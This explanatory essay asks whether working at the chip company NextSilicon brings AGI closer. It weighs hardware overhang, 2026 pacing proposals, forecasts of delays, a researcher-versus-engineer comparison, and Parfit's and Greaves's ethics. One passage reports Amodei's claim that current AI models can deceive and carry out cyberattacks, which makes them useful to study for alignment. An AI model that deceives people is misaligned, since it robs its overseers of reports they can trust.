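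In an example with invented numbers, one human-level AI needs 10,000 chips. If the software arrives when the world has 20,000 suitable chips, there can be two such AIs. If it arrives ten years later and the number of chips has doubled every year, there can be about 2,000.

In *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010), Shulman and Sandberg examined an older argument that cheap hardware would lead to human-level AI before 2060. The argument's weak point is its assumption that software soon follows hardware. In his own account of the work, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Sandberg noted that computing capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without an equally radical improvement in AI. He argued that some research has to happen in sequence, so 10,000 people working for one year probably can't match 1,000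 people working for ten.

The two researchers concluded that if hardware is what limits AI, the first human-level system will use about as much computing power as its developers can afford, leaving little to run copies. Further progress will then have to wait for more chips. If software is the limit, they expected hardware to keep improving beyond what human-level AI needs, and the AI to arrive later but much more abruptly. Sandberg thought it was hard to make a coherent case for a late but smooth arrival. He also raised the possibility of deliberately slowing chip improvement, but asked who would want to do that.

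Their argument weakens Bostrom's because it implies that the same chip can't fully cause both of the harms he worries about. Faster chips bring AGI forward if hardware is the limit, but then little spare capacity is left. If software is the limit, they enlarge the jump but hardly change when AGI arrives.

Since 2010, the evidence that hardware is an important limit has grown, because AI has improved so much with larger training runs. A reader in the *Superintelligence* group, commenting on *Superintelligence 6*, thought AI had probably already used up its overhang and that this could happen only once. The title of Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) fits that view, as does the shortage of memory.

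But better software can create a new overhang. If a model needs 100 chips and a new method lets it run on ten, a full data centre has room for ten times as many copies. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* considers AI systems that make a long series of such improvements without waiting for new hardware. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that AI's self-improvement would accelerate like this. If he is right, there is much less reason to worry about an abrupt transition, and the main remaining concern is lost time.

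### The dispute over Sam Altman's chips

Some people have used the overhang argument to defend faster AI development. If developers use hardware as it arrives, they don't build up a large unused stock, and society encounters improvements in AI one at a time. In February 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that short timelines were more likely to lead to a slow *takeoff*, the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence, because there would be "less of a compute overhang".

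A year later, news reports said that Altman was seeking as much as $7 trillion to expand the world's production of chips. Garrison Lovely's *Sam Altman’s chip ambitions undercut OpenAI’s safety* (2024) pointed out that making far more chips undermines the safety case for developing AI quickly, if that case depends on chips still being scarce.

In the LessWrong dispute that followed, one participant defended the plan by arguing that anything that brings AGI sooner makes the transition slower. A critic answered with two thought experiments. In the first, a century of technical progress happens overnight. Speeding everything up this way produces extremely powerful AGI by tomorrow, which is the fastest takeoff imaginable. In the second, everyone on Earth hibernates for 20 years and then carries on. AGI arrives 20 years later, but the takeoff is exactly as fast as it would have been.

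The hibernation example also shows that delaying AGI has no value in itself, since the alignment researchers were asleep too. The danger depends on how much safety work people finish before AGI and how far spare hardware gets ahead of the other things AGI needs. The critic concluded that anyone who wants a slow takeoff should hold back the current bottleneck, and that many people who expect AGI from today's methods think this is largely chips. The defender conceded that they had perhaps got carried away.

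Another participant, who worked on AI accelerators, thought the danger depended on the type of chip. In their example, investors ignore AI for 20 years while general-purpose chips become 256 times cheaper. Hardware that would have cost $7 trillion then costs $27 billion, and somebody eventually trains an enormous network on it with no experience of networks of intermediate size. The participant argued that chips built for today's networks carry less of this risk because they are used right away and may run a radically new kind of AI badly.

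The critic agreed that flexible chips are the more worrying kind if the danger is an unexpected new algorithm, but denied that building AI-chip factories would reduce the number of flexible chips, because factories can switch products and new factories make every kind of chip cheaper.

This argument counts against NextSilicon because Maverick-2 is a flexible chip that mostly does non-AI work. It could be part of an overhang even if it never runs one of today's AI models. But NextSilicon seems to have sold too few chips for this to be more than a minor concern.

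### If training slows while chips improve

Limits on AI training could create an overhang on both purpose-built and general hardware. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* gives two conditions for such limits to cause rapid progress later. Someone must suddenly lift or evade the limits, and AI must then be able to catch up on most of the progress it missed.

Suppose governments stop all AI research for two years, while the world's stock of AI chips keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI found for the latest year. When the ban ends, developers have 6.8 times as much computing power and the same algorithms. If effective compute normally grows 24-fold a year, the extra computing power equals about seven months of ordinary progress. The ban would have delayed AI by about 17 months instead of 24, and developers would make those seven months of progress in the time it takes to train one model.

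If developers bought no chips during the ban, they would catch up less. Two years of price-performance gains at 49% a year would give them 2.2 times as much computing power per dollar, equivalent to three months of progress. But if researchers kept improving algorithms in secret or in small experiments, developers could make up much more of the delay.

In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, Heninger (2023) looked for past cases in which a technology leapt ahead after a restriction ended, and found none. A commenter suggested the navies that treaties limited between the world wars as an example. Tonnage figures seemed to show a rebound for the US navy and maybe Italy's, but not for the other great powers, and preparations for war could explain any rebound. A reader of the AI Impacts blog thought AI might differ from most technologies because its bottleneck is computing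 power, which keeps getting cheaper while AI research stands still.

AI companies now pay for much of the progress in chips. If a ban stopped them from training larger models, they might buy fewer chips, and sales of chips for phones, games and simulation would have to fund a larger share of the progress. Makers of non-AI hardware would then have more influence over how effective the ban was. However, demand for existing AI models could keep AI companies buying chips.

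### The 2026 pacing proposals

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. The signatories, who include Pachocki of OpenAI and Kaplan of Anthropic, asked for the option to slow down but didn't propose a specific pace.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI development to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He argued that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when studying models for signs of dangerous behaviour was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers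 can learn from them. He thinks spending an extra year or two on alignment before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

If Amodei is right, time gained now is worth much more than time gained earlier, so it matters when hardware improves. A chip improvement that added a lasting 1% to AI's effective compute in 2015 would have brought today's models and AGI forward by the same amount, leaving the useful period between them unchanged. The same improvement today would shorten that period.

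In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI's self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. The speed limit would be a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help improve later ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day version, which may lengthen over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

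Forecasters have estimated the effects of such measures. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) considered a six-week delay to a pretraining run. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated how long a waiting period would delay superintelligence. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) proposed capping the share of a company's computing power that goes to capabilities research.

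| Measure | Estimated delay | Forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | 2–3 days to dangerous abilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | 37 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90-day wait | 3.5–5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | 126 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
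| 15% cap on capabilities research | About a year to an intelligence explosion | Larsen and Dean |

The two estimates of the waiting periods agree fairly well, but they aren't independent, because both use the AI Futures Project's model. The delays are short partly because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

Hardware growth would affect a cap on research more than it would affect a short wait. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company uses 64% of its computing power for capabilities research. Cutting that to 15% reduces its research computing by a factor of 4.3. If the company's total computing power grows 2.6-fold a year, the permitted 15% equals the old amount after about a year and a half. At fourfold growth this takes little more than a year, so faster hardware growth weakens the cap. The remaining chips would mostly serve customers, but if the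 government suddenly removed the cap, the company could switch them back to research almost at once.

In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) prefers pacing to a pause for a related reason. He thinks stopping AI and then resuming in a worse position would be a blunder, while pacing means continually choosing the speed. A limit that rises in small steps also avoids the sudden release that an overhang requires. Kaplan points out that limits based on text prediction ignore reinforcement learning. A company could use spare chips for that stage of training to make a model more capable without crossing the limit.

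More hardware could even make a slowdown easier to accept. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and argues that this lead lets it slow down without falling behind. If this is right, American-owned chips help safety somewhat. Lifland thinks that making the risk very low requires a slowdown of many years, which would outlast the American lead and so probably require an agreement with China.

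### The case for speed

People who expect great benefits from AI see the same speed-up as a good thing. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and in his September essay he recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He opposes stopping AI development completely, partly because of these benefits and partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

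Bostrom accepted that speed looks better from a *person-affecting* perspective, which counts only the interests of people who already exist, because most of them will die within a century unless technology prevents it. His case against faster hardware takes an *impersonal* perspective, which also counts everyone who might live later. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he argued that extinction is so great a loss on this view that lowering its chance by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years.

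But delaying AGI can save lives on balance even if only people alive today count. About 62 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year. Suppose AGI would prevent half of these deaths as soon as it arrived, so that each year of delay means 31 million more deaths. A year's delay would still save more lives than are lost if it lowered the chance of AGI killing everyone by at least 0.38 percentage points. Someone who puts the total risk at 0.1% should therefore want AGI sooner, while someone who puts it at 10% should want the delay if a year of work would remove even a twenty-sixth of the risk.

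NextSilicon might bring AGI forward by half an hour, which on the same assumptions would save about 1,800 lives through earlier cures. If a year of delay would lower the risk by one percentage point, that half hour would also cause about 4,700 deaths in expectation. These numbers are only as reliable as the guesses behind them, but they show that a tiny change in the date can matter morally in either direction.

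Opponents of faster AI development disagree about what an extra year would accomplish. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog at 90 kilometres an hour, and says that Amodei is offering to slow to 85 when the driver needs to stop. *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, from the website of a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues against hurrying because nobody is close to knowing how to make AIs care about what their designers want. It adds that even if no hardware sat idle beforehand, the chips used to train an AI can then run many copies of it.

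Extra time from slower hardware progress could be used for more than alignment. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that during an intelligence explosion, institutions would also have to settle questions such as how to share power, much faster than they were designed to. So someone who expects alignment to be easy can still object to faster hardware, while someone who thinks alignment can't be solved in any realistic amount of time has less reason to care about a few extra months. The disagreement is mostly about how much another year would reduce the risk, which nobody has measured.

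## Comparing hardware work with direct work on AI

In 2022 a commenter guessed that 40 people joining NextSilicon would be less risky than one person going into AI capabilities research. Testing this guess requires comparing NextSilicon's estimated effect on AI timelines with that of one capabilities researcher. Nobody has measured the researcher's effect, but a rough calculation is possible.

### What one researcher adds

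Suppose 10,000 people do capabilities research, their work makes algorithms six times as efficient each year, and a 1% larger workforce would speed up this progress by 0.5%. The sixfold gain is a published estimate, but the other two numbers are assumptions. The speed-up is less than proportional because researchers duplicate one another's ideas and compete for the same chips.

One more researcher makes the workforce 0.01% larger, so progress runs 0.005% faster. Over a year, this adds to effective compute:

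0.005% × ln(6) = 0.009%

If effective compute grows 24-fold a year, as in the main case for chips, a year of one researcher's work brings AGI forward by about 15 minutes.

The 40-to-one guess allows each NextSilicon employee a fortieth of that, or 22 seconds. For a firm of 400 people, slightly more than NextSilicon had in mid-2025, the guess is right if the whole firm adds less than about 0.09% a year to the compute AI can use. The earlier sales cases compare with that limit as follows:

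| NextSilicon's sales | Effect on AI compute | Employees who match one researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Low case | −0.004% | None, because they delay AI |
| Middle case | +0.008% | 450 |
| High case | +0.2% | 18 |
| Average, weighted by probability | +0.02% | 180 |

On average, 40 employees would bring AGI forward by about 3 minutes and the researcher by about 15, so the guess holds. It fails in the high case, where NextSilicon sells most of its chips to AI companies and 40 employees would bring AGI forward by more than twice as much as the researcher.

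### Which assumptions decide the answer

The next table changes one assumption about researchers at a time and keeps NextSilicon's average effect of 0.02%.

| Changed assumption | One researcher adds | Employees who match one researcher |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.009% | 180 |
| 2,000 researchers | 0.045% | 900 |
| 50,000 researchers | 0.0018% | 36 |
| Algorithms improve 1.9-fold a year | 0.0032% | 64 |
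| Algorithms improve tenfold a year | 0.0115% | 230 |
| 1% more researchers speed progress by 0.1% | 0.0018% | 36 |
| 1% more researchers speed progress by 1% | 0.018% | 360 |

The rate of algorithmic progress matters least, because the calculation uses its logarithm. The number of researchers matters more, and it depends on who counts as a researcher. An adviser quoted in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, started from the roughly 6,000 authors who attended NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in 2021. If there are 6,000 researchers, one researcher would match about 300 hardware employees. But many conference authors are students whose work never reaches a leading model. If most progress comes from a couple of thousand people at a few labs, a job at one of those labs does several times as much harm as the main estimate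 implies.

The 0.5% speed-up is the hardest assumption to check. If a shortage of chips limits research, extra people achieve little. AI systems also now do part of the work, which could make an extra person nearly irrelevant, or more valuable if the labs lack human judgement.

NextSilicon's future sales could change the answer most. The guess would be wrong if the high case had a probability of about 45% instead of 10%. Two smaller errors in the same direction would also make it wrong. For example, with 20,000 researchers and a 30% chance of the high case, 30 employees would have as much effect as one researcher.

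The comparison also covers only one year, and a good algorithm keeps its effect for longer than a batch of chips does. Someone who does research for five years might bring AGI forward by 75 minutes, if nobody else would have had the same ideas. An employee who spends five years at NextSilicon still brings it forward by only about 5 seconds, because the chips from the early years matter little by the end. The guess therefore looks more likely to be right over a whole career than over one year.

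### If someone else would take the job

All these figures are averages per head. The counterfactual effect of taking a job also depends on who would do it otherwise.

If the next candidate would do 90% as much, taking the job adds only a tenth of the position's effect. This leaves the ratio unchanged if labs and chip companies can replace people equally well. But suppose a famous lab can find someone 90% as good, while NextSilicon, which needs people who understand dataflow compilers, can only find someone half as good. The researcher then adds 1.5 minutes and the employee 2.5 seconds. It now takes 36 employees to match the researcher, so the guess narrowly fails.

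80,000 Hours considers replaceability a weak excuse for working at an AI company. Its guide says a job offer is some evidence that the applicant would do better work than the runner-up, which is bad if the work is harmful. High salaries and fast hiring suggest that labs are short of talent, so an extra applicant probably increases how much work they do. The guide also says that replaceability is usually too hard to model to be an important factor, and that there is a strong common-sense case against doing harmful work even if it would happen anyway. The first two points, about how much work the labs do, seem right for labs that hire as fast as they can, but replaceability probably matters more at a chip start-up with a fixed budget and number of posts.

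The applicant's own alternative matters as well. Many of NextSilicon's engineers could design AI chips instead. AI chips improve by about 49% a year in performance per dollar. If 20,000 engineers produce that improvement, and 1% more of them would again speed it up by 0.5%, one engineer adds

0.00005 × 0.5 × ln(1.49) = 0.001% a year

That is about a ninth of what the AI researcher adds, but 20 times the 0.00005% that a NextSilicon employee adds on average. If there is more than a one-in-20 chance that she would otherwise have designed AI chips, her joining NextSilicon delays AGI on average.

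NextSilicon as a whole slows AI down if it keeps more than 20 of its 400 employees out of AI chip design, which seems quite likely because Nvidia employs thousands of people in Israel. In the high case, where each employee adds 0.0005%, the firm would have to keep about 200 out of that work.

The calculation assumes that the AI chip maker can't replace her. If it finds someone 90% as good, it loses only 0.0001%. NextSilicon's average contribution then outweighs the loss unless the chance that she would have worked for the AI chip maker is at least one in two. The engineer who would have taken the NextSilicon job if she had refused it may go to Nvidia instead, which would offset some of Nvidia's loss. And if she moves to Nvidia after five years, AI benefits from what she learned at NextSilicon.

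So replaceability and outside options can reduce how much joining NextSilicon speeds up AI, or even mean that joining delays it. They hardly strengthen the case for capabilities research, because few of the people who could do that work would otherwise do something that speeds up AI even more.

### Do five seconds matter?

Even five seconds could matter, because a catastrophe with AGI would affect everyone on Earth. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that it is a mistake to ignore tiny effects on very large numbers of people.

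In Parfit's best-known example, a thousand torturers each have one victim. Each torturer turns a switch on the victim's machine a thousand times. No single turn makes a difference that the victim can feel, but together they cause severe pain. Then the torturers change their method, and each presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer exactly as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit concluded that each torturer acts just as wrongly as before.

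He made a similar point about small chances. An engineer may reasonably ignore a one-in-a-million risk of killing one person. But if a nuclear reactor has many components, each with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster on any given day, a designer who ignores those chances will fairly soon have a disaster.

If delaying AGI by a year would lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point, bringing it forward by five seconds causes about 13 deaths in expectation, while earlier cures might save about five people. On the same assumptions, the researcher's 15 minutes cause about 2,300 deaths in expectation. These figures are unreliable, but they show why a five-second speedup can't be dismissed just because it is short.

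Parfit's principles don't condemn the landlord who rents offices to DeepMind, although the usual reply is that such a standard would. He held that an act harms people only if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. If another landlord would have rented DeepMind a similar building that week, the first landlord has made no difference to DeepMind's work.

Parfit saw that judging an act only by whether it makes someone worse off excuses some guilty people. If two people shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him, neither has made him worse off. Parfit therefore added that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together cause harm. To avoid counting everybody as responsible, he included only the acts of the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. The victim would also have survived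 if both gunmen and a bystander had acted differently, but the bystander is not in the smallest group because the gunmen could have prevented the death without him.

This test gives different results for AI researchers and chip engineers. AGI would be much further away if every capabilities researcher had stopped work in 2022, but it would come at nearly the same time if every designer of simulation chips had stopped. Like the landlord, a NextSilicon engineer therefore isn't part of the group that brings about AGI, but she is still responsible for whatever difference she makes on her own.

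Parfit later thought that even the appeal to groups was unnecessary. In *What We Together Do* (1988), a rough draft, he withdrew it and wrote that the mistake had been his. He held instead that each person should do whatever has the greatest expected goodness, given the evidence and what others are likely to do. On that view, small shares add up, and each should be counted at its actual size. The landlord's share is close to zero, the engineer's is a few seconds in one direction or the other, and the researcher's is several minutes.

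### Sharing out the blame

A worker who can be replaced may have no counterfactual effect, even if the job has one. Suppose a job at a chip company would bring AGI forward by six seconds, and the company has two equally good applicants who would otherwise do nothing. Neither applicant makes any difference, because the other would take the job, so the company alone is counterfactually responsible for all six seconds.

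Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, prefers to divide credit with a method from cooperative game theory. In this method, the three parties are imagined to arrive one at a time in a random order, and each gets the credit for whatever becomes possible when it arrives. A party's *Shapley value* is its average credit over all possible orders.

The company and the two applicants can arrive in six orders. In two of them the company comes first, so the next applicant to arrive makes the job possible and gets the credit. In the other four, at least one applicant is already waiting when the company arrives, so the company gets the credit.

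| | Counterfactual effect | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Company | 6 seconds | 4 seconds |
| First applicant | 0 | 1 second |
| Second applicant | 0 | 1 second |

With seven applicants instead of two, the company's share would rise to 87.5%. This assigns most of the responsibility to whoever created the position, which seems about right.

Unlike counterfactual effects, Shapley values always add up to the total effect. In one of Sempere's examples, ten people each copy and release a language model, and the first release does all the damage. Because the others would have released it anyway, each person's counterfactual effect is zero, and so is the sum. The Shapley method assigns each of them a tenth of the damage, which makes it a useful correction for anyone tempted to publish a dangerous result because someone else soon will.

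However, it is a poor guide to choosing a job. The second applicant gets a second of blame whether or not the company hires her. Parfit described this problem in 1984. Four people can save a hundred trapped miners by standing on a platform. Five people are available, and one of them could save ten other people by himself. If all five stand on the platform and share the credit equally, each is credited with saving 20 people, which is more than ten. But the other four would save the miners without the fifth person, and the ten people he could have saved die if he joins them.

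Sempere gives a counterexample in which twenty people can each do a project worth 10 alone, for a total of 200, or join a project worth 100 that needs all of them. Each could claim the whole 100 as a counterfactual effect, so they may all join and achieve half of what they could have separately. This happens because each person treats the other 19 as already committed. Joining is the right choice if the 19 really are committed, but otherwise the 20 should talk to one another first.

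The shares also depend on whether one counts a contributor as one party or several. In Sempere's vaccination example, a charity sends reminders that lead half a million more people to get vaccinated. The charity gets credit for 250,000 if the government counts as one party, but only about 45,000 if the government counts as ten necessary agencies. An AI chip needs a designer, a foundry, memory makers, equipment suppliers and a power company, and nobody can say how many parties that is. Cale's friends would do better to use counterfactual effects to decide whether to take a job, and leave Shapley values to people judging an industry's record.

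### Five ways to decide

The cautious commenter in the 2022 thread would avoid anything AI needs unless that meant a large personal sacrifice. This rule is simple, and someone who follows it doesn't need to estimate anything, so they can't bias an estimate to justify taking a well-paid job. But the rule is hard to follow, even for the commenter who proposed it. The commenter's example of computing work that lowers risk was making it easier for people to publish and find information. Someone considering a job at a site for sharing scientific papers replied that improving the site might speed up machine-learning research. And if NextSilicon happens to delay AI by keeping engineers away from Nvidia, avoiding NextSilicon isn't the cautious choice.

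Others would estimate the good and bad effects of each option and choose the best on average. Parfit's 1988 draft illustrates why the average matters. Ten miners are trapped by rising water in one of two shafts, and nobody knows which. Closing the first gate saves all ten if they are in the first shaft and none if they aren't, and the second gate does the same for the second shaft. Closing a third gate saves nine wherever they are. Closing the third gate is the right choice, even though one of the other gates would save all ten. Likewise, a job can be a reasonable choice even if it might turn out badly. But Parfit's example supplies the numbers, while an applicant to NextSilicon has to guess most of them, and people who want a job tend to make guesses that favor taking it. 80,000 Hours is also wary of weighing harms against benefits in this way because people can use it to justify unethical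 actions.

A third approach is to refuse harmful jobs as a policy, expecting that similar people will reason the same way. One participant in the thread suggested that engineers pledge to work only for organisations that met certain safety standards, to show labs how much talented engineers cared about safety. A single refusal achieves little, but if 5% of the 10,000 researchers refused, progress in algorithms would slow by 2.5%, which would delay AGI by about five days for each year the boycott lasted. The boycott might also change how the labs behave.

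Whether such a pledge works depends on how many people join. Parfit discussed theories on which each person should play a part in the best overall pattern. He wrote that "it can be disastrous to ignore what other people will in fact do". If most researchers don't share the worry, the labs will move just as fast but lose the employees most likely to object to something reckless. A boycott of NextSilicon seems pointless even if it works perfectly. If all 400 employees left and the company closed, AGI would come about half an hour later on average, and some of the employees would go to AI chip makers.

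The fourth option is to take the job and give money away. According to one reply in the thread, even 1% of income would probably be enough for work as indirect as compilers. On a salary of $200,000, that is $2,000 a year. Five seconds less of safety work raises the risk of extinction by about 1.6 in a billion, again assuming that a year is worth one percentage point. The donation offsets this if a billion dollars of alignment work would lower the risk by at least 0.08 percentage points. That isn't a demanding requirement, so 1% is probably enough for compiler work. The AI researcher would have to give about $360,000 a year on the same terms.

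Donating works only if more money for alignment research reduces risk, and some people think the field mainly lacks time or good ideas. It is also easier to plan to donate than to keep donating for ten years. Anyone who can afford to donate from a NextSilicon salary could also do so from most other engineering salaries, so donating is a weak reason to choose that job.

Some people want to set timelines aside and ask only what reduces the risk from AI. One advocate argued that fear distorts these decisions. People accept a vague story about how a paper might speed AI up, but doubt an equally vague story about how a worried researcher might make colleagues take the problem seriously. A critic answered that extra time is itself one way to reduce risk, and that some actions shorten timelines a lot for very little benefit. The critic is right in general, since nobody can know that an effect is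 negligible without first estimating it. But the rough estimate for NextSilicon is small enough that an applicant could reasonably ignore it and think about what else to do with a career.

### What 80,000 Hours advises

80,000 Hours' career review *AI hardware* comes close to that last position. It encourages people who already understand AI chips to move into AI governance, where they could estimate how fast chips are improving, design ways to monitor large training runs, or work out whether security features built into chips could help enforce rules. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the think tank IAPS, wrote the review as a contractor, according to IAPS's *How Expertise in AI hardware Can Help with AI Governance*. The review builds on his work at IAPS, so some enthusiasm for the field is to be expected.

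The review describes chip industry jobs mainly as a way to gain skills and connections, and warns that the work could accidentally speed up AI. It rates Nvidia as the best place to learn and lists other chip companies as promising too. Nvidia is presumably among the worst places for anyone who wants to avoid speeding up AI, so an engineer who plans to spend three years learning and then move into policy might prefer a company like NextSilicon. High pay can make it hard to leave, so the review suggests saving more than usual or giving away everything above a fixed amount.

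As a rule of thumb, 80,000 Hours also suggests avoiding work that has speeding up advanced AI as a primary effect. It extends many of its concerns about AI labs to AI hardware companies such as Nvidia. NextSilicon's work on simulation chips clearly satisfies the rule. It is less clear whether its planned Arbel processors do, since they are partly for AI agents.

The best argument for the review's advice is that the governance field is small. The review estimated that in mid-2023 only 13 to 32 people worked full time on AI hardware with the aim of reducing existential risk. One more person would have made the field 3% to 8% larger, whereas one more capabilities researcher enlarges the capabilities workforce by about 0.01%. The governance field has probably grown since then, and few engineers would suit it or want to move to Washington. But for an engineer who would suit it and is willing to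 move, the choice between NextSilicon and governance matters far more than NextSilicon's effect on timelines.

### Cluelessness

A more fundamental objection is that there may be no point in estimating anything when the estimates are this small. Taking a job has many effects that nobody can foresee, and they will almost certainly be larger than a five-second change in the date of AGI.

The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, distinguishes two versions of this worry. Helping an old woman across the road delays other people by a few seconds, which can change which child a couple conceives that night, and that child might become a dictator. But not helping her could lead to a dictator in the same way. Since there is no more reason to expect a dictator from one choice than from the other, the two possibilities cancel out when comparing expected value. Greaves calls this *simple cluelessness*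 and doesn't think it should stop anyone from acting.

*Complex cluelessness* is harder to dismiss. It arises when there are real reasons to think one option would have much better long-run effects, different reasons to think the other would, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is donating money for malaria bednets. The nets save children's lives but also affect the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. These arguments aren't symmetrical, so we can't assume they cancel out.

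A job at NextSilicon involves both simple and complex cluelessness. Its effect on traffic in Tel Aviv is a case of simple cluelessness. Its effect on AI is a case of complex cluelessness, because the chips might run AI, compete with AI chips for memory, or keep engineers away from Nvidia, and there is separate evidence for each of these effects. Both 2% and 20% seem reasonable as estimates of the chance that an engineer would otherwise design AI chips. At 2%, her joining NextSilicon brings AGI forward by about 3 seconds on average, while at 20% it delays AGI by about 15 seconds.

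Greaves considers the idea that a rational person in such cases should keep a set of probabilities in mind rather than settle on one. If some probabilities in the set favour taking the job and others favour refusing it, a liberal rule permits both options, because neither is worse on every probability. A strict rule forbids both, because each is worse on at least one. On a third rule, there is no fact about whether either option is permissible. Greaves thinks the third rule best explains why such choices feel uncomfortable, though she allows that the sceptics may be right that people should just pick a probability and act on it.

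Other philosophers take the problem more seriously. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that her distinction fails and that cluelessness is worse than she believes. In *Simplifying cluelessness*, Trammell (2019) outlines the problem without using sets of probabilities, and thinks it is real and that standard decision theory can't handle it.

Because of cluelessness, we can't say confidently whether one more engineer at NextSilicon brings AGI closer. Cluelessness matters much less when comparing the engineer with an AI researcher, because that comparison depends mostly on the size of their effects. Across the low, middle and high cases, the estimated effect of a NextSilicon employee ranges from delaying AGI by one second to bringing it 50 seconds closer, while the main estimate for the researcher is a change of 15 minutes.

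Cluelessness doesn't favour refusing the job either, because the alternatives have the same problem, including those that people recommend for reducing risk. For example, 80,000 Hours warns that limiting access to AI chips could increase tension between countries or concentrate power in a few hands. Greaves lists choosing a job among the everyday decisions with this structure, and observes that most people make such decisions without much distress, using their judgement when the arguments don't settle the question. For Cale's friends, that would mean deciding about NextSilicon mostly on the pay, the work and what they could do next.
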